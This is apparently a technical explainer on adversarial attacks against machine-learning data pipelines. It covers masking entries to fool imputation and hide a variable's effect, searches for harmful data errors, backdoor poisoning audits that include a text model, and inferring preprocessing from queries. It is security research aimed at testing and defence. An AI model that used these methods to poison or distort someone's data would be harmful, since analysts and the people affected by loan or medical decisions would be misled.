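Suppose a bank uses records of 200 past loans to test whether owning a home predicts repayment. In these records, 80 of the 100 homeowners and 60 of the 100 renters repaid. An attacker hides the home-ownership entry for 25 of the 40 renters who defaulted, which is 12.5% of the entries in that column. If the bank drops incomplete rows, 75 renters remain, of whom 60 repaid. Both groups now have a repayment rate of 80%, so home ownership looks irrelevant.

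Hiding the entries of 25 randomly chosen renters wouldn't have this effect. About 15 of them would have repaid, so the other 75 would still have a repayment rate of about 60%. The attack works because it selects entries by both home ownership and repayment. The hidden entries are missing not at random (MNAR), since whether an ownership entry is missing depends partly on ownership itself.

### What a mask does to each method

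Dropping incomplete rows also discards the correct values in their other columns. In the example, the bank loses the records of 25 defaults and estimates the overall repayment rate at 80% instead of 70%.

Mean imputation keeps those rows. With owners coded as 1 and renters as 0, it fills each gap with 100/175, or 0.57. Rows at the column's mean don't change a regression line's slope, so the slope for home ownership is again zero. But the model now predicts a 70% chance of repayment for everyone. That is the correct overall rate, so the damage is harder to notice. In models with several features, row deletion and mean imputation usually give different coefficients.

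Median imputation does worse here. Most of the recorded entries are ones, so the bank treats all 25 defaulting renters as owners. The repayment rate becomes 64% for owners (80 of 125) and 80% for renters (60 of 75), which reverses the relationship.

The median of a yes/no column can also jump after a tiny change. A column with 51 ones, 49 zeros and 30 missing values has a median of 1. If an attacker hides three of the ones, 48 ones and 49 zeros remain, and the median is 0. Median imputation then fills the 30 original gaps with 0 instead of 1, and the three new gaps with 0 as well. The share of ones in the completed column falls from 62% (81 of 130) to 37% (48 of 130). Hiding 2.3% of the entries therefore changes about a quarter of them. With mean imputation, the fill value would move only from 0.51 to 0.495. The median is less fragile in a column of closely spaced numbers, where hiding a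 few entries moves it only to a nearby value.

Regression imputation predicts a missing value from the row's other columns, using a regression fitted to the rows where the value is recorded. An attacker who hides some of the recorded values can therefore change the slope of the regression line. Suppose two people with one year in their job earn 20 and 30, and two with five years earn 40 and 50. The fitted line rises by 5 per year and predicts an income of 65 after nine years. If the attacker hides the 20 and the 50, the line rises by only 2.5 per year and predicts 50. The attack lowers the imputed income by 15, although all the incomes still in the table are true.

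Nearest-neighbour imputation fills a gap with the column's average over the k most similar rows that have a value there. If the three nearest applicants earn 30, 32 and 34, the imputed income is 32. If an attacker hides the 30 and the next most similar applicant earns 60, the imputed income rises to 42. Hiding an entry changes only the imputed values that relied on it, so an attacker could target one person. Hiding entries in the columns used to measure similarity can also change which rows count as neighbours.

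### Turning the mask into probabilities

The attacker can't try every mask, because a table with N rows and d columns has 2^(Nd) of them.

Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, avoided this search by choosing probabilities instead of a mask. They targeted an analyst who learns cause-and-effect relationships using full-information maximum likelihood, which fits a joint distribution to the recorded entries without filling the gaps. Avoiding imputation therefore doesn't protect an analyst by itself. But the attack relied on a Gaussian model, which doesn't suit yes/no outcomes or categorical features.

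The more general attack by Koyuncu and colleagues works on any model that minimises a differentiable average loss. The attacker chooses a rule p(r | x; φ), which gives the probability of each possible mask r for a row x, and tunes the parameters φ. The rule can use the whole row, including the label and the very value it may hide. The attacker solves

min_φ g(θ̃(φ)) + λ Ω(φ), where θ̃(φ) = argmin_θ f̃(θ, φ)

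Here g measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, Ω is the expected share of hidden entries, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for hiding entries. The inner problem models the analyst, who handles the missing values and then trains a model. The analyst's real loss depends on a binary mask, so the attack replaces that loss with a smooth surrogate, f̃.

For row deletion, the stand-in comes from the law of large numbers. In a large table, the average loss over the complete rows approaches a weighted average over all rows, where each row's weight is its probability of staying complete. If p_i(φ) is that probability for row i and J is the loss on one row, then

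f̃(θ, φ) = Σ p_i(φ) J(x_i; θ) / Σ p_i(φ)

In the homeowner example, the attacker hides 25 of the 40 defaulting renters, so each of those 40 rows stays complete with probability 0.375 and every other row with probability 1. Weighted by these probabilities, the 40 defaulting renters count as 15, and the repayment rate among renters is 60/75, as before. The loss changes smoothly with the 0.375 probability, which gives the attacker a gradient.

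Imputation is harder because the fill value depends on many rows at once, so the rows are no longer independent. Koyuncu and colleagues first treat the fill value as fixed, then replace it with its large-sample value. For mean imputation in column j, that value is

μ_j(φ) = Σ_i q_ij(φ) x_ij / Σ_i q_ij(φ)

where q_ij is the probability that the attacker leaves the entry in row i and column j visible. This is the ordinary formula for the fill value with probabilities in place of mask entries. The stand-in for the training loss is

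f̃(θ, φ) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_r p(r | x_i; φ) J(x̂_i^r; θ)

The row x̂_i^r has its recorded values where the mask r is 1 and the fill values μ_j where r is 0. Each row enters the loss once for every possible mask, weighted by the mask's probability. If the attacker can hide entries in only one column, each row enters once with its recorded value in that column and once with the column's fill value.

*Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives a similar stand-in for regression imputation. It replaces the imputer's coefficients with those of a regression that weights each row by the probability that the variable being imputed is visible in that row.

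The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the stand-in loss with the current probabilities.
2. Measure the distance from the attacker's goal and the expected share of hidden entries.
3. Use the implicit function theorem to find how the trained model responds to φ.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent.

At the end, the attacker draws a mask from the tuned probabilities, hides the chosen entries and delivers the table.

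If d columns may have gaps, each row has 2^d possible masks, so the stand-in has up to N·2^d terms for N rows. That is far fewer than the 2^(Nd) possible masks for the whole dataset, but still about a billion terms for 1,000 rows and 20 columns. Koyuncu and colleagues found that hiding entries in one or two well-chosen columns was enough, which leaves at most four masks per row. In the 2024 experiments, the longest run took less than half an hour on a desktop processor.

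The large-sample step doesn't smooth the median of a yes/no column, which still jumps when the expected share of ones among the observed values passes one half, however large the table is. Koyuncu and colleagues give no stand-in for median imputation and leave nearest-neighbour imputation to future work. An attacker can still attack such methods with a search that only runs the pipeline.

### Making a relevant variable look irrelevant

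The attackers in the first experiments want an analyst to conclude that a particular variable doesn't matter. They aim for the model the analyst would get by leaving that variable out. That model's other coefficients fit the data as well as possible, which limits the loss of accuracy.

Koyuncu and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression on two features, x and y. The attacker hides the x value in 8.4% of the rows, and the analyst uses mean imputation. The decision boundary becomes horizontal, so x no longer affects the prediction. The p-value for x is 0.688, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while accuracy falls by only 0.4%. Analysts often drop variables with large p-values, even though a large p-value doesn't show that a variable has no effect.

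They also attacked four public datasets. The target variables were local median income in a model of Californian house values, alcohol content in a model of wine ratings, the instalment rate in a German credit dataset, and sex in a model of diabetes progression. In each case, the attacker hid entries only in the target variable's column. When the attack matched the analyst's method of handling missing values, the average p-value always rose above 0.05. Hiding the same share of entries at random never raised it above 0.004.

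Attacks on mean imputation hid 18.1% of the income entries, 5.5% of the alcohol entries and 4.5% of the instalment rates. Alcohol is one of 11 features in the wine data, so the hidden alcohol entries are only 0.5% of all feature entries in that dataset.

On the wine data, test accuracy was about 72% both with and without the attack, but on the housing data, the mean-imputation attack raised the scaled mean squared error from 0.42 to 0.59. It also changed the coefficient for the average number of rooms from −0.12 to 0.35 and the one for bedrooms from 0.78 to −1.42, so an analyst would have misjudged the roles of these features as well as that of income.

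### Transfer to other imputers

An attacker may not know how the analyst handles gaps, so Koyuncu and colleagues also tested mismatched pairs. One of the analyst's options was MICE, which stands for multiple imputation by chained equations. It predicts each incomplete column from the others, draws the imputed values partly at random and cycles through the columns several times. *Exploiting the Data Gap* gives the average p-values, shown here for attacks aimed at mean imputation and at row deletion:

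| Analyst's method | Mean attack: housing | Mean attack: wine | Mean attack: credit | Deletion attack: housing | Deletion attack: wine | Deletion attack: credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.869 | 0.749 | 0.543 | 0.731 |
| Row deletion | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.488 | 0.099 | 0.641 | 0.789 |
| Regression imputation | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.424 | <0.001 | 0.590 | 0.782 |
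| MICE | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.407 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.698 |

Attacks on row deletion transferred well to mean imputation, but attacks on mean imputation transferred well to row deletion only on the credit data. The homeowner example suggests why. The attacker wants the bank's model to predict 70% for everyone, as it would without the ownership column. Under mean imputation, hiding 25 entries achieves this. Under row deletion, hiding the same entries gives 80%. To get 70% among both the remaining owners and the remaining renters, the attacker must hide the entries of about 33 owners who repaid and 14 renters who defaulted.

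This second mask hides nearly twice as many entries, but 70% of the hidden rows are also repaid loans. The bank could fill all the gaps with any value from 0 to 1, and the repayment rate would stay at about 70% for both groups. A mask that works against row deletion in this way therefore also works against mean and median imputation. In the experiments, the attacks on row deletion likewise hid two to three times as many entries as those on mean imputation. On the housing data, they hid 40.2% of the income column, far above the "less than 20%" in the paper's abstract.

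MICE was the most robust method tested. It kept the target variable significant on the housing and wine data, but not on the credit or diabetes data. Significance understates the damage, however, because a small coefficient can still be significant in a large table. Koyuncu and colleagues also measured how far the analyst's coefficients were from the attacker's goal, relative to the size of the goal's coefficients. With MICE on the housing data, this distance was 1.16 when entries were missing at random and 0.27 under the row-deletion attack. The attack therefore moved the coefficients about three-quarters of the way to the attacker's goal, even though income remained significant.

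### Reversing a treatment effect

A second set of experiments used data on twins who each weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The dataset has 11,400 pairs and 30 background variables, and the researchers used it to study whether being the heavier twin affects a baby's risk of dying. Mortality was 17.69% among the lighter twins and 16.08% among the heavier ones, so the average treatment effect was −1.61 percentage points. To imitate an ordinary study, in which nobody observes both outcomes, they kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair.

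The attacker wanted the analyst to find an effect of +10 points, as if greater weight made death much more likely. The attacker could hide only two variables, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, and planned the attack using a logistic regression. The analyst used mean imputation, followed by one of four models. One was linear, T-Net and TARNet are neural networks, and a causal forest combines many decision trees. Koyuncu and colleagues also limited the share of rows in which the attacker could hide entries. The table gives the average estimated effect over five trials, in percentage points:

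| Analyst's model | 100% of rows | 75% of rows | 50% of rows | 25% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| T-Net | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Linear | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With access to every row, the attacker hid 7.2% of the entries in the two columns and came close to the target for three of the four models. This is a strong result because the attacker had planned for a much simpler model than the neural networks. The estimates also rose when the analyst used MICE or a causal forest that handles missing values directly.

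The evidence is weaker for attackers who control few rows. Koyuncu and colleagues write that the attack consistently produced estimates with the wrong sign, but when the attacker had access to 25% of rows, T-Net's estimate was −1.5, almost exactly the true effect. T-Net was also unreliable without an attack. Its average estimates ranged from −1.7 to −4.7 when entries were missing at random.

Limited access also makes the attack easier to notice. At 50% access, the attacker hid 24.3% of all entries in the two columns. Nearly half of the attacker's own entries in these columns were therefore missing, compared with none in the other half of the table. At 25% access, about half of the attacker's entries in these columns were again missing. An analyst who compared the data sources would notice the difference immediately.

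### Imputation quality when observed values are false

Studies of imputation more often measure how close the filled values are to the true ones. *Studying the robustness of data imputation methodologies against adversarial attacks* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) examines how this accuracy changes when an attacker alters the observed values instead of choosing the mask. *A Data-Centric Approach to Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Abreu and Lorena, 2026) summarises the results, averaged over datasets and missingness rates.

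The fast gradient sign method, which shifts each value in the direction that raises a classifier's loss, was the most damaging attack overall. When values were missing at random, it raised the mean absolute error of nearest-neighbour imputation from 0.186 to 0.288, and that of MICE from 0.208 to 0.371. Projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and is usually the stronger attack on classifiers, raised the error by at most 3%. Both methods are designed to mislead a classifier, so their effect on an imputer may be largely incidental. GAIN, an imputer that uses neural networks, had a lower error under attack in seven of 11 comparisons, though its error without an attack was the highest of the four imputers.

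Neither average imputation error nor average model performance measures how far imputed values distort the relationship between a feature and the label, which an attacker can exploit by choosing which values to hide. In one set of tests in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026), models recovered 89.0% of their complete-data performance with mean imputation, 88.8% with nearest neighbours and 88.6% with the median. Although these methods perform almost equally well on average, hiding three deliberately chosen entries can make the results of mean and median imputation diverge.

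### Possible defences

Koyuncu and colleagues know of no defence designed for attacks that hide values. *Deception by Omission* had already listed defence as an open question in 2023.

*Exploiting the Data Gap* also tests a defence against ordinary poisoning, in which the analyst scores each training row by its usefulness for predicting clean validation data and discards the lowest-scoring rows. The attack targeted row deletion, while the analyst used mean imputation. On the housing data, income became significant again after the analyst discarded 30% of the rows. On the wine data, alcohol was still not significant after half were discarded. The paper calls these defences ineffective, which is a little too strong given the housing result, but discarding 30% of a table is a large loss of data. The defence also needs clean validation data, and an analyst with enough of it could estimate the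 relationship directly from that data.

Multiple imputation fills the table several times with different random draws, fits a model to each version and averages the coefficients. If W is the average squared standard error, B is the variance of the coefficient between versions and m is the number of versions, the combined variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) B

The second term accounts for uncertainty about the missing values, but standard multiple imputation assumes that they are missing at random (MAR). In the homeowner example, 20 of the 35 defaulters with a recorded entry own a home, so the imputer would label about 57% of the 25 defaulters with hidden entries as owners. On average, the repayment rate is then 70% for both owners and non-owners. More draws would only make the bank more confident in this false result.

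*Exploiting the Data Gap* uses only one MICE imputation at a time. It suggests that combining several could weaken the attack, but does not test this. But combining imputations could help an attacker who wants a variable to look insignificant, because the extra variance raises its p-value.

Sensitivity analysis tests a conclusion under several assumptions about the missing values. The analyst imputes the values as if they were missing at random, shifts all the imputed values by an amount δ, refits the model and repeats this for a range of δ. The aim is to find the tipping point, the δ at which the conclusion changes, and then judge whether missing and recorded values could plausibly differ by that much.

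For a yes/no column, the analyst can vary the share of ones among the gaps. Let s be the share of homeowners among the 25 defaulters with a hidden entry. The repayment rates are then

owners: 80 / (100 + 25s), renters: 60 / (100 − 25s)

If s = 0, the rates are 80% and 60%, which are the true values. At s = 0.57 they are equal, and at s = 1 they are 64% and 80%. The bank can't tell which value of s is correct, but it can see that the data are compatible with a strong effect in either direction, so it would no longer conclude that home ownership is irrelevant.

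This protection holds whatever the attacker's strategy. Because the attacker only hides true values, the original table is always among the possible completions, so an analyst who considers all of them will include the right one. However, the resulting range of answers is wide, and each naturally missing value widens it further. With many columns, the analyst can't try every completion, so calculating the range requires special methods, such as training models over all possible completions at once. The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst considers only a few values of δ.

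Another option, checking the mask for suspicious patterns, is prone to false alarms because natural gaps have patterns too. Zhu and colleagues mention, for example, that a "low-risk" label in hospital records leads to fewer lab tests. In nine-tenths of the incomplete census columns they studied, the gaps were highly predictable, so a check for predictable gaps would flag almost every column, with or without an attack. *Exploiting the Data Gap* also cites a 2008 proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the recorded data equally well, so no check of the table can separate the two.

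Information from outside the table can help. The bank can compare the gaps in one supplier's data with those in other suppliers' data or in earlier deliveries. It can also ask whoever collects the data to sign each complete record, including any blank fields. Anyone who handles the record later would then invalidate the signature by removing an entry, but they could still withhold the whole record, and the original collector could still leave fields blank.

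The most direct check is to recover some of the missing values. If the bank contacted five of the 25 defaulters, it would find that all five were renters. The chance of this would be only about 1.4% if the entries were missing at random. A few phone calls could provide evidence that no analysis of the table can, as long as the bank can still reach these people and trust their answers.

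## Searching for harmful errors by running the whole pipeline

A black-box search needs no derivatives. It changes the training data, reruns every step of the pipeline and uses the test score to choose the next change. Because each run recomputes the fill-in values, cutoffs and column choices, the score includes effects that approximate gradients leave out. But each run returns only one number, and a table has many entries to change.

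### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let F(x) be the test score when the training table contains the numbers x_1, …, x_d. To estimate how the score responds to entry j, a tester can raise it by a small amount h, rerun the pipeline and compute the forward difference

∂F/∂x_j ≈ (F(x + h·e_j) − F(x)) / h

where e_j is 1 for entry j and 0 for all the others. A full gradient takes d + 1 runs, as *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) notes. A table with 30,000 rows and 8 numerical columns has 240,000 entries, so one gradient takes 240,001 runs. At one second per run, that is almost three days for a single step of an attack that may need hundreds of steps.

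There is a cheaper variant that changes all the entries at once in a random direction. According to the short history in *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026), researchers have used finite differences since the 1950s and studied random directions since the 1960s. Rando, Molinari and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences*, give the estimate from ℓ directions p_1, …, p_ℓ as

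g = (d/ℓ) Σ_i [(F(x + h·p_i) − F(x)) / h] · p_i

The term in square brackets is the slope along one direction, and the factor d/ℓ compensates for the directions that the tester did not try. Measuring the slope along one direction takes only two runs of the pipeline. If F is smooth, the average over many draws is close to the true gradient, but a single estimate is mostly noise.

The size of this noise is easy to calculate if F is exactly linear and every direction has length 1. Relative to the length of the true gradient, the typical error is √((d − 1)/ℓ) for independent directions and √(d/ℓ − 1) for directions at right angles to one another. For the table with 240,000 entries, this gives:

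| Directions | Error, independent | Error, at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 60,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 120,000 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 240,000 | 1.0 | 0 |

Guessing a gradient of zero would give an error of 1. The noisy estimates are still somewhat useful, because they point slightly the right way and small steps along them help on average. Rando and colleagues found that using directions at right angles to each other gave more accurate estimates for a similar amount of computation. In a table this large, though, the benefit appears only when the number of directions is a sizeable fraction of the number of entries.

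Using the runs more cleverly is unlikely to remove the problem. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) explains informally that a gradient contains d numbers while a score is one number, but it also says it is not fully known how many of the extra evaluations are unavoidable when scores are exact. Successful demonstrations tend to be small. *An Optimal Structured Zeroth-order Algorithm for Non-smooth Optimization* (2023) reports better results with several directions per step than with one, using 4,000 evaluations on functions of 50 variables. At the same 80 evaluations per variable, the case in the table above would take 19.2 million runs.

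### Jumps, discrete values and noisy scores

Finite differences with a small h miss jumps, just as exact derivatives do. In the earlier example, where the filter's cutoff is 7, moving the attacker's point x from 10 by 0.01 leaves the mean at 2, so the estimated slope is zero.

With a larger h, some runs can land across the cutoff. If the attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation h to x, the random-direction estimates average out to the slope of a smoothed score, which is F averaged over nearby values. This slope exists even where F jumps. At x = 10 with h = 2, it is −0.04, so the attacker correctly moves x back towards 7. But 93% of the runs still land above 7 and return the same mean of 2, so most runs give the attacker no information. With h = 0.5, only about one run in a billion would land below the cutoff. A very large h blurs the position of the best value, much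 as a soft sigmoid does.

The test score also changes in jumps. Accuracy on 1,000 test loans moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and AUC changes only when two loans swap places in the ranking. A tiny change to one training entry will therefore usually leave both unchanged, even if every preprocessing step is smooth. The tester can avoid this by scoring the model's predicted probabilities with a smooth loss. Randomness in the pipeline can instead create a false slope. If two runs on the same table differ by 0.002 by chance, dividing by h = 0.01 gives a slope of 0.2.

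For discrete entries, the tester can change one at a time and record the result. This gives the exact effect of each single change, but not of several together. In the earlier yes/no column with 51 ones and 49 zeros, the median falls from 1 to 0 if an attacker hides three of the ones, but stays at 1 if only one is hidden. A tester who tried every entry separately would wrongly conclude that the fill-in value was stable.

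Rando and colleagues compared their estimates on standard problems that had no discontinuities, so their results provide little evidence about pipelines with outlier filters or column selection.

### Describing an error by a rule

The noise in a random-direction estimate shrinks if the search perturbs fewer numbers. *Position* (2026), a paper on training neural networks without exact gradients, describes this for model parameters, where the variance is proportional to the number perturbed. For training data, a tester can search over short descriptions of errors instead of treating each entry as a separate unknown. An error such as "applicants with less than two years in their job leave the income field blank 60% of the time" may affect thousands of entries, but the tester can describe it with only a column to corrupt, a condition and a rate.

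SAVAGE, the tool that Zhu and colleagues built, searches over rules of this kind. It represents each one in three parts.

The dependency graph shows what influences an error. It has a node for each clean column A, another for its corrupted version A*, and nodes for random noise. It may also have a node S that determines whether a row gets into the table. An arrow from A to B* means that the value in column A affects whether or how column B goes wrong. Arrows never form a loop, nothing points to a noise node, and nothing leads out of a corrupted column or S. The graph only has to record how errors arise, so it can leave out how the clean columns cause one another.

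The selection pattern picks out the rows at risk. It is a list of ranges, one for each column A that has an arrow into the corrupted column, and a row t matches if

l_A ≤ t[A] ≤ u_A for every such column A

Setting the two bounds equal selects a single value, such as one region.

The corruption template specifies what happens to the matching rows but leaves some settings open. Filling in these settings gives a concrete error. For example, a template for missing values can delete the value in each matching row with probability p.

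Zhu and colleagues' example of missing repayment outcomes, mentioned earlier, shows how the three parts fit together. Y is the true outcome, Y* is the recorded one and D is the applicant's demographic group. The dependency graph has arrows from Y, D and the noise N to Y*. The template is

Y* = missing if D = d, Y = y and N ≤ p; otherwise Y* = Y

With d = minority, y = reject and p = 0.95, rejected minority applicants have the 95% chance of a missing label described earlier. These labels are missing not at random (MNAR). The example is slightly imprecise because Y is supposed to be repayment, but "reject" describes an application.

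Suppose the group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 were rejected. On average, 380 of these lose their label. If the pipeline drops rows without a label, 620 remain and only 20 of them are rejections. The share of rejections falls from 40% to 3%, so a model trained on this table would learn that lenders hardly ever reject applicants from this group.

Small changes to the template produce other errors. Replacing "missing" with 1 − Y flips a yes/no label, and setting S to 0 removes the whole row. The model can also combine errors. In a predictive policing example, the recorded crime label is wrong more often for some groups, and police patrols determine which neighbourhoods appear in the data.

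Rules like these leave out many possible errors. If applicants hide their income whenever their debt is more than half of it, the affected rows lie on one side of a sloping line, and no single pair of ranges for income and debt describes them exactly. A rule also can't pick out 50 unrelated rows that happen to be influential, as an attacker poisoning the data might. But rules describe errors in plain terms, so the user can judge whether such an error could happen and, if it couldn't, exclude it and run the search again.

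### Two nested searches

Let M be a concrete error and M(D) the table it produces from the clean table D. In the notation used earlier, with 𝒜 for the pipeline and Ψ for the test score, SAVAGE looks for the M that minimises the expected value of

Ψ(𝒜(M(D)), D_test)

To keep the search manageable, it covers one type of error and one corrupted column at a time. It therefore doesn't look for the worst combination of different errors, such as wrong labels and missing rows, although the formal model can express such combinations.

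Zhu and colleagues call their method bi-level optimisation. The outer search chooses which columns appear in the selection pattern, and the inner search sets the ranges and the rate. Both minimise the same test score, so in principle they are one minimisation split in two for convenience. In the bilevel problem of a poisoning attack, by contrast, the inner problem is training. SAVAGE treats training and preprocessing together as a black box, and its search uses only the final score.

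The outer part is a beam search, a greedy search that keeps several candidates instead of one. It starts with every pattern that uses a single column. After the inner search has found the most harmful settings for each pattern, the beam search keeps the few patterns with the lowest test scores and extends each by one column. For example, if a pattern based on occupation does the most damage, the next candidates might combine occupation with age, gender or race. The search stops when another round doesn't lower the test score further or the patterns reach a maximum number of columns.

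The inner part uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a common method for tuning models. It first runs the pipeline with a few random settings. It then splits the settings into a harmful set, which has the lowest test scores, and the rest, and fits a probability density to each group. Next, it tries a setting where the ratio of the first density to the second is high. Suppose a pattern hides the incomes of applicants with fewer than c years in their job. If 40% of the harmful settings but only 10% of the others had c between 4 and 6, the ratio in that range is about 4, and the estimator will probably try another value there. The estimator uses the scores only to sort the settings, so a jump in the score does not produce a huge false slope.

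Each trial follows the same sequence:

1. Choose the ranges and the rate, and adjust them if they break the user's limits.
2. Draw the noise for each row and corrupt the table.
3. Refit the preprocessing steps and train the model.
4. Score the model on the test data and update the two densities.

For example, if 30% of the rows match the pattern and the budget is 10% of the rows, the rate can be at most one-third.

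A search over a table with 8 columns might keep 3 patterns in each round, allow up to 3 columns per pattern and give each pattern 100 trials. The first round has 8 patterns. Extending the best three by each of the other 7 columns adds at most 21, and extending the best three pairs by each of the other 6 adds at most 18. The total is at most 47 candidates, or 4,700 runs, for one corrupted column. At one second per run, the search takes less than an hour and a half, compared with almost three days for a single forward-difference gradient. The number of rows affects how long each run takes, but not the number of runs.

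With only 8 columns, trying all 92 patterns of up to three columns would also be feasible and would take about twice as much computation. Beam search saves more computation in wider tables. With 30 columns, there are 4,525 such patterns, and the same beam search would test at most 201 of them.

The search can miss a harmful pattern whose parts look harmless on their own. It tests a pair of columns only if at least one of them ranked in the top three by itself. If the most damaging rule combines the columns ranked fourth and fifth, the search may never test it.

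### Fewer and cheaper runs

Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation further by discarding some patterns in advance. For missing-value errors, their rules require the pattern to include both the column that loses values and the label. They reason that gaps are hardest to repair when they depend on the missing value itself, and that gaps that depend on the label distort what the model learns about the label.

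To check these rules, they tuned every possible dependency graph for one dataset of employee resignations and one automated cleaning tool. The rules cut 5,619 graphs to 1,769 and kept all 16 of those that lowered AUC by at least 0.24. They were less reliable for the next most harmful graphs, removing 76 of the 204 that lowered AUC by between 0.16 and 0.24. The rules therefore work well for finding the worst case in that dataset, but they are less helpful to an organisation that knows its own errors follow a different pattern. If a faulty web form hides the income field in one region, the gaps depend on neither income nor repayment, and a search with these rules would skip them.

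A second way to reduce computation is to run the search on a surrogate. Some cleaning tools try out many pipelines internally, so each run is slow. Zhu and colleagues first search with a fast imputer that predicts each incomplete column from the others. They then transfer the worst dependency graph to the slow tool and tune only its ranges and rate. For two of the slow tools, they also ran the full search directly, and the AUC differed from the transferred result by less than 0.01.

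Searching on a surrogate pipeline works if it shares a weakness with the real one, which isn't guaranteed. When an attacker hides three entries from the nearly balanced yes/no column, the fill-in value barely changes under mean imputation but flips under median imputation. A search that used mean imputation as the surrogate could therefore rank that column low and never pass it on to final tuning on the real pipeline, which doesn't reconsider the columns.

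The third way to shorten the search is to run it on a sample of the rows. For a table of 3.2 million mortgage applications, Zhu and colleagues searched a 1% sample, about 32,000 rows, and found that the errors it produced had a similar effect on the full table. Sampling works less well for small groups. A group of 300 applicants would have about three members in such a sample, too few to show how errors in their records affect the results. Retesting the errors on the full table can confirm that they are harmful there too, but it can't show which other errors a search on the full table would have found.

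Running trials in parallel has no such drawback as long as each pattern still gets the same sequence of trials. It reduces the running time but not the total computation.

### Varying the amount of poison

SAVAGE looks for the worst error within a budget. A tester can also fix the attack and measure how large a budget it needs. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) does this for backdoors, a form of data poisoning. A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and behaves normally on other inputs.

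Because nobody knows in advance which backdoor an attacker will choose, they use an artificial one that is very easy to learn. A fixed random pattern covers 5% of each poisoned input, and all the poisoned inputs have the same label. They argue that no sensible attacker would use such a large trigger, because a patch of that size can often fool an unpoisoned model at prediction time. Realistic backdoors have smaller or more complicated triggers, so the model should need more examples to learn them.

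The audit trains 27 models while the share of poisoned training examples rises from 0.001% to 1%. For each model, it measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's answer. The "resistance point" is the share at which this success rate is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. The method then searches for training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, that keep ordinary accuracy high and the backdoor's success low. A new audit measures the improvement:

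| Dataset | Resistance point | In examples | After tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.035% | 21 | 0.120% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 0.031% | 50 | 0.121% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.006% | 3 | 0.032% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.004% | 51 | 0.010% | 57.9% | 54.6% |
| RTE (pairs of texts) | 0.402% | 10 | 1.566% | 70.2% | 68.9% |

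Three poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for the attack to succeed on CIFAR-10. Tuning raised that number to about 16 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The more resistant settings also lowered accuracy on cats when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training set, presumably because a model that learns little from a few poisoned images also learns less from a small group of genuine ones. Strict outlier filters have the same side effect.

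Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the resistance point an empirical lower bound on the poison that other backdoors need. The audit shows that three images are enough to plant one artificial backdoor. They assume that no realistic backdoor needs fewer, and support this by testing four others on CIFAR-10, which needed between 0.018% and 0.256% of the training images. An attack easier to learn than the artificial one would make the bound wrong.

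The experiments use neural networks for images and text, and vary only the training settings of the pipeline. They don't include imputation, outlier removal or feature selection. The method would also need a new artificial trigger for tables, because 5% of an applicant's eight columns is less than half a column.

### Inferring preprocessing from a model's answers

SAVAGE and Mithridates retrain a model for every trial, which an outsider normally can't do. But an outsider who can send inputs to a finished pipeline may be able to work out its preprocessing. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) shows how to do this for image classifiers that return only a label.

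Existing attacks create adversarial examples by submitting many slightly different images and watching for a change of label. If the pipeline first shrinks or crops each image, many different images become identical before they reach the model, so the attacker wastes queries on changes that have no effect. In one test, one such attack needed an average change of 3.7 (Euclidean distance) to fool a model without preprocessing, but 28.5 with it. Running the attack for longer did not close the gap.

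Their remedy is to guess the preprocessing and check the guess. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change that reaches the model is likely to alter at least one of the two labels. To test a guess that the pipeline crops a border 16 pixels wide, the attacker scrambles that border in both images and resubmits them. If a label changes, some of those pixels must have reached the model, so the guess was wrong. If neither label changes in repeated tests, the border probably doesn't reach the model, and the attacker can try a wider one.

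On models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying the preprocessing took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for resizing when the attacker considered a wide range of sizes. Resizing took 49 queries when the attacker considered only common sizes. The attacker can then focus on changes that remain after preprocessing. For one type of resizing, this reduced the average change needed to cause an error from 16.5 to 3.7, close to the 3.6 needed for a model without preprocessing.

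Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test tables, but part of the idea applies to them. If a bank's model uses income in thousands of euros and replaces missing values with 85.1, an application with a blank income gets the same score as one with an income of 85.1. If the score rises steadily with income, an outsider who can see the score could find this value to the nearest thousand euros in about ten queries, by repeatedly halving a range from 0 to 1,000. Queries can also suggest which columns the pipeline kept, because changing a dropped column never affects the score.

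Such queries reveal the pipeline's settings but not how it computed them. The outsider would learn that the fill-in value is 85.1 without learning whether it is a mean. A poisoner would need to know this to predict how new training data would change the value. Outlier removal is even harder to detect this way because it normally isn't applied to queries.

### Damage found and damage possible

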